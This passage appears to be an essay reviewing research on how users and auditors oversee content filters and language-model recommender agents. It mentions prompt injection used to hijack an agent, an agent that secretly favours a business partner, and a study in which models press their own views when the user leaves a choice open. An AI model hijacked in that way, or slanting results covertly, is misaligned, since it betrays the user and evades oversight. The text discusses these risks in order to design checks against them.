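Green (2021) makes a broader version of this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 policy documents that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some let officials overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information.

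Green found little evidence that people can reliably do any of this. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the US often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, which led to more detention. Explanations sometimes made matters worse by leading people to trust incorrect recommendations.

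According to Green, human oversight policies then do harm in two ways. They make flawed algorithms seem safe to adopt, because a person is supposedly watching. They also shift the blame for errors from the leaders who chose the system to front-line staff who have little power over it.

Green's evidence about people's ability to oversee algorithms applies only partly to personal filters. A police officer has to decide whether two faces match, and a judge has to predict what a stranger will do. A user who overrules a mail filter is deciding what they themselves want, so the correction is more likely to be right.

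Once a feed has a "not interested" button, the company can blame a bad feed on the user who didn't press it. Sterz and colleagues' reasoning implies that this is fair only to the extent that the user had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent the problem. Their account also allows for shared responsibility, and the company usually has more power and knowledge than the user.

Green proposes that a government agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. A platform could similarly publish tests of its controls before citing them as a protection. This would put the burden of proof on the platform, which has the data.

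Even people who agree to supervise an AI system can find the work unrewarding. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops in which people with a background in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for the system's particular weaknesses or focused on borderline cases.

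People may also stop monitoring a system because it has worked well for some time. Sterz and colleagues cite research on this "learned carelessness" and note that it can be rational to turn to other tasks when a system is reliable. Someone who has seen no mistakes from their spam filter for a year has a good reason not to open the spam folder, even though any messages it wrongly blocked would be there.

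### Occasional review and safe defaults

Supervision can be periodic. If the user with six filters read 100 random hidden items from each once a month, the work would take about ten hours a year instead of 61. A sample of 100 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one miss if elusion has risen to 3%. In the running example, 3% elusion would mean about 28 misses a day instead of 5. A monthly check could therefore detect a serious failure, but it wouldn't catch a gradual decline until the decline had gone quite far.

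Goyal and colleagues recommend that controls stay within reach without always being visible, and that software offer the next useful action instead of every available control. A mail filter might notify the user that it has hidden three messages from someone they used to answer. The user could review this notice in seconds, but it would reveal only the kinds of mistake the developer had thought to look for.

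Trattner acknowledges that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. Although a default can't be tailored to what one person finds relevant, it can make errors less harmful. For example, a filter could keep the messages it hides instead of deleting them, and let through mail from anyone the user has recently written to.

Defaults are least useful to people with unusual needs. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) interviewed 12 people who found ordinary online content distressing for personal reasons. One participant had such a severe phobia of centipedes that they threw and broke their phone when a picture of one appeared, but no sensible default would hide centipedes from everyone.

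### Handing the work to someone else

A user can also delegate the work to a filter that someone other than the platform runs. Such software, often called middleware, selects or reorders the platform's content, as Bluesky's custom feeds do. The user then mainly has to decide whose filter to trust. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh point out that the provider still defines the categories and thresholds, so users choose from presets.

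*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) argues that middleware has largely stalled for lack of data. Conventional recommenders infer what an item is about, and who will like it, from the behaviour of huge numbers of users. Platforms refuse to share this behavioural data, citing competition and data protection law.

Lazar and colleagues propose using a language model agent instead, which is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks. It can judge an item by reading it, so it doesn't need other people's clicks. Their design has four parts:

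1. A record of the user's preferences, which the user can inspect and correct.
2. A record of what the agent has shown recently, so that it can avoid repetition.
3. A way to find new items, either on one platform or by browsing the web.
4. A reasoning step that uses the other three to choose and rank items.

Such an agent could collect research papers from journals, mailing lists and forums, or friends' posts from several social networks, and present them in one feed. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) calls these agents "Attention Guardians". It emphasises that the agents could learn people's values by discussing those values with them, whereas today's recommenders infer what people like from what they do.

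Delegating supervision to an agent could greatly reduce the user's work. An agent with access to the 940 items that the example filter hides each day could read them all, and the user would supervise one agent instead of six filters. But the agent is itself a filter, so it can also miss things, and an error in its record of the user's preferences affects every source at once.

Lazar and colleagues concede that there is "no easy solution" to the burden on users, and that an agent's stated reasons may not match how it reached a decision. They also warn about prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in a message or web page. A sender could use it to make an advert look urgent. In a worse case, an attacker could take over an agent that holds a detailed description of the user. They consider the threat serious but not clearly worse than the present situation.

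### Who checks the agent

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes platform agents from agent advocates. Platform agents belong to companies that stand between users and everyone else, and act in those companies' interests. Agent advocates act only for the user, as a lawyer acts for a client. The paper favours advocates but says that ensuring an agent's loyalty is "far from solved".

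Kapoor and colleagues suggest that agents carry credentials listing their capabilities, the tools they can use and who is accountable for them. A credential could also certify that the agent owes its user a duty of loyalty. They would like agents to use open models, which a company can't later withdraw or redirect, and to run on the user's own device or in a private cloud.

A credential describes an agent in general, so it can't show that the agent made good choices for one person yesterday. The user still needs some way to check. Each check can be much smaller than the one before, so this need not lead to an endless series of checkers. The first agent might read 1,000 items, a second agent from another provider might disagree with it about ten of them, and the user could judge those ten. Also reviewing a few hidden items chosen at random would give the user some chance of finding items that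 both agents wrongly hid.

Some faults are too small for one user to detect. Suppose an agent secretly favours a business partner, raising the partner's share of the feed from 10% to 12%. Someone who sees 60 items a day would get about seven of the partner's articles instead of six, which is well within normal variation. An auditor looking at 1,000 such users would count about 7,200 a day instead of 6,000, a difference far too large to be chance. Only an outside body with access to many users' results can do this kind of check.

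The auditor also has to test the kinds of request people actually make. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) forced language models to take a side on a question, then compared how they responded to different requests. One model preferred REST to GraphQL, two ways for programs to exchange data. It wrote a very good argument for GraphQL when a user who leaned towards GraphQL asked for one, but made a case for REST when the user asked for help deciding. Models from different companies varied widely in how strongly they pressed their own position.

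The experiment was about advice, not filtering, but people give filters both kinds of request. A user might order a filter to "hide football" or leave the judgement to the model by asking it to "show me what matters today". An agent could obey every order and still favour its own opinions when the user leaves the choice open. According to *Advising or Convincing?*, the standard industry test for one-sidedness resembles the request for an argument, so it could miss this behaviour.

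### When the operator earns money from attention

*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that a model can't be a user's trusted agent while a company optimises it for platform profit. It adds that a more capable model doesn't solve the problem, because it is also better at holding attention.

The claim is too absolute. A mail provider that blocks spam pleases its customers and benefits too. The conflict arises when users want less of what earns the operator money. If someone asks for only the day's 20 best posts, an operator that sells advertising loses whatever it would have earned from the next 80. In the example of the excluded illness, the operator gains reading time if one article is enough to bring the topic back.

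Some users already suspect such a conflict. In *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), a study of tools for self-control on Facebook, participants doubted that the company would provide effective tools, because it makes more from advertising when people stay longer. Their answers show that they distrust Facebook but don't establish whether it would provide such tools.

Charging users a fee removes the direct link between attention and income, but some conflicts of interest remain. A subscription business wants to keep its subscribers, and Kapoor and colleagues note that an agent that has learned about someone for years is hard to replace. They also accept that companies offering agent advocates would face the same commercial pressures as platforms and might later change direction.

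How the operator makes money affects what kind of checking is enough. If the operator gains nothing from particular mistakes, the user's samples and corrections may be adequate. If it earns money from attention, the mistakes may systematically favour whatever keeps people watching. The operator may also write the explanations, keep the log of hidden items and choose the sample that the user reviews. Users then need evidence selected by someone else, such as an outside audit or a competing agent's results.

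Delegation also changes who has to meet the four conditions. The agent takes over much of the causal power and epistemic access, so the operator's intentions become as important as the user's. An agent can make up for a user's lack of self-control, because it won't open a celebrity clip out of boredom. But an agent that holds users to their better intentions must also give them a reliable way to change their minds.

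Users can benefit from this only if platforms allow outside agents. Kapoor and colleagues expect platforms to restrict these agents and want competition regulators to stop them from doing so. They also propose extending data portability rules so that people can switch to another provider. A preference record in plain language would make switching easier, since another agent could read it.

### Excluding whole topics or viewpoints

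An agent that works only for the user would presumably hide any subject on request. YouTube doesn't offer this, citing the risk of echo chambers.

Some users need to exclude a whole topic. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh interviewed a military veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder for whom any political content was a trigger. It reminded the veteran of once having to stand by and watch an attack on civilians. A button for rejecting one post at a time is little use to someone in this position, because they have to see each post before they can reject it.

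Lazar and colleagues think fears about filter bubbles are probably exaggerated, because most people don't confine themselves to a narrow range of opinion even though they already can. An agent could also follow an instruction to include a variety of views. But Lazar and colleagues criticise today's recommenders for leaving little room for social goals, such as healthy democratic debate, that no individual's clicks express. If many people filtered out politics, respecting their choices would conflict with that goal.

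Excluding a topic is easier to defend than excluding a viewpoint. Someone who hides all news about immigration knows that they aren't following the subject, but someone who hides only one side's arguments still reads about it regularly and may come to believe that side has little to say. But people have long been free to choose a newspaper that shares their politics, and a platform that overrules a similar choice has to decide which opinions a person ought to see.

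Rashed and Jahanbakhsh's browser extension, DIY-MOD, changes only the distressing part of a post instead of hiding the whole post. For example, it can blur an area, redraw a photograph in the style of a painting or rewrite a sentence. Someone recovering from an eating disorder could see friends at a restaurant without seeing the food in detail. In two user studies, people reported a greater sense of agency and safety. The extension marks everything it changes. It is less suitable for the veteran, because the subject itself is distressing.

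Trattner's distinction between recommendations and deliberate choices resolves part of the disagreement. The veteran could keep politics out of the recommendations and still look up the date of an election. Excluding a viewpoint from recommendations would likewise leave its supporters' articles available through search. A platform that still refuses to exclude such content, for the sake of public debate, should say so beside the control. Otherwise, users may spend months pressing a button that isn't designed to do what they want.
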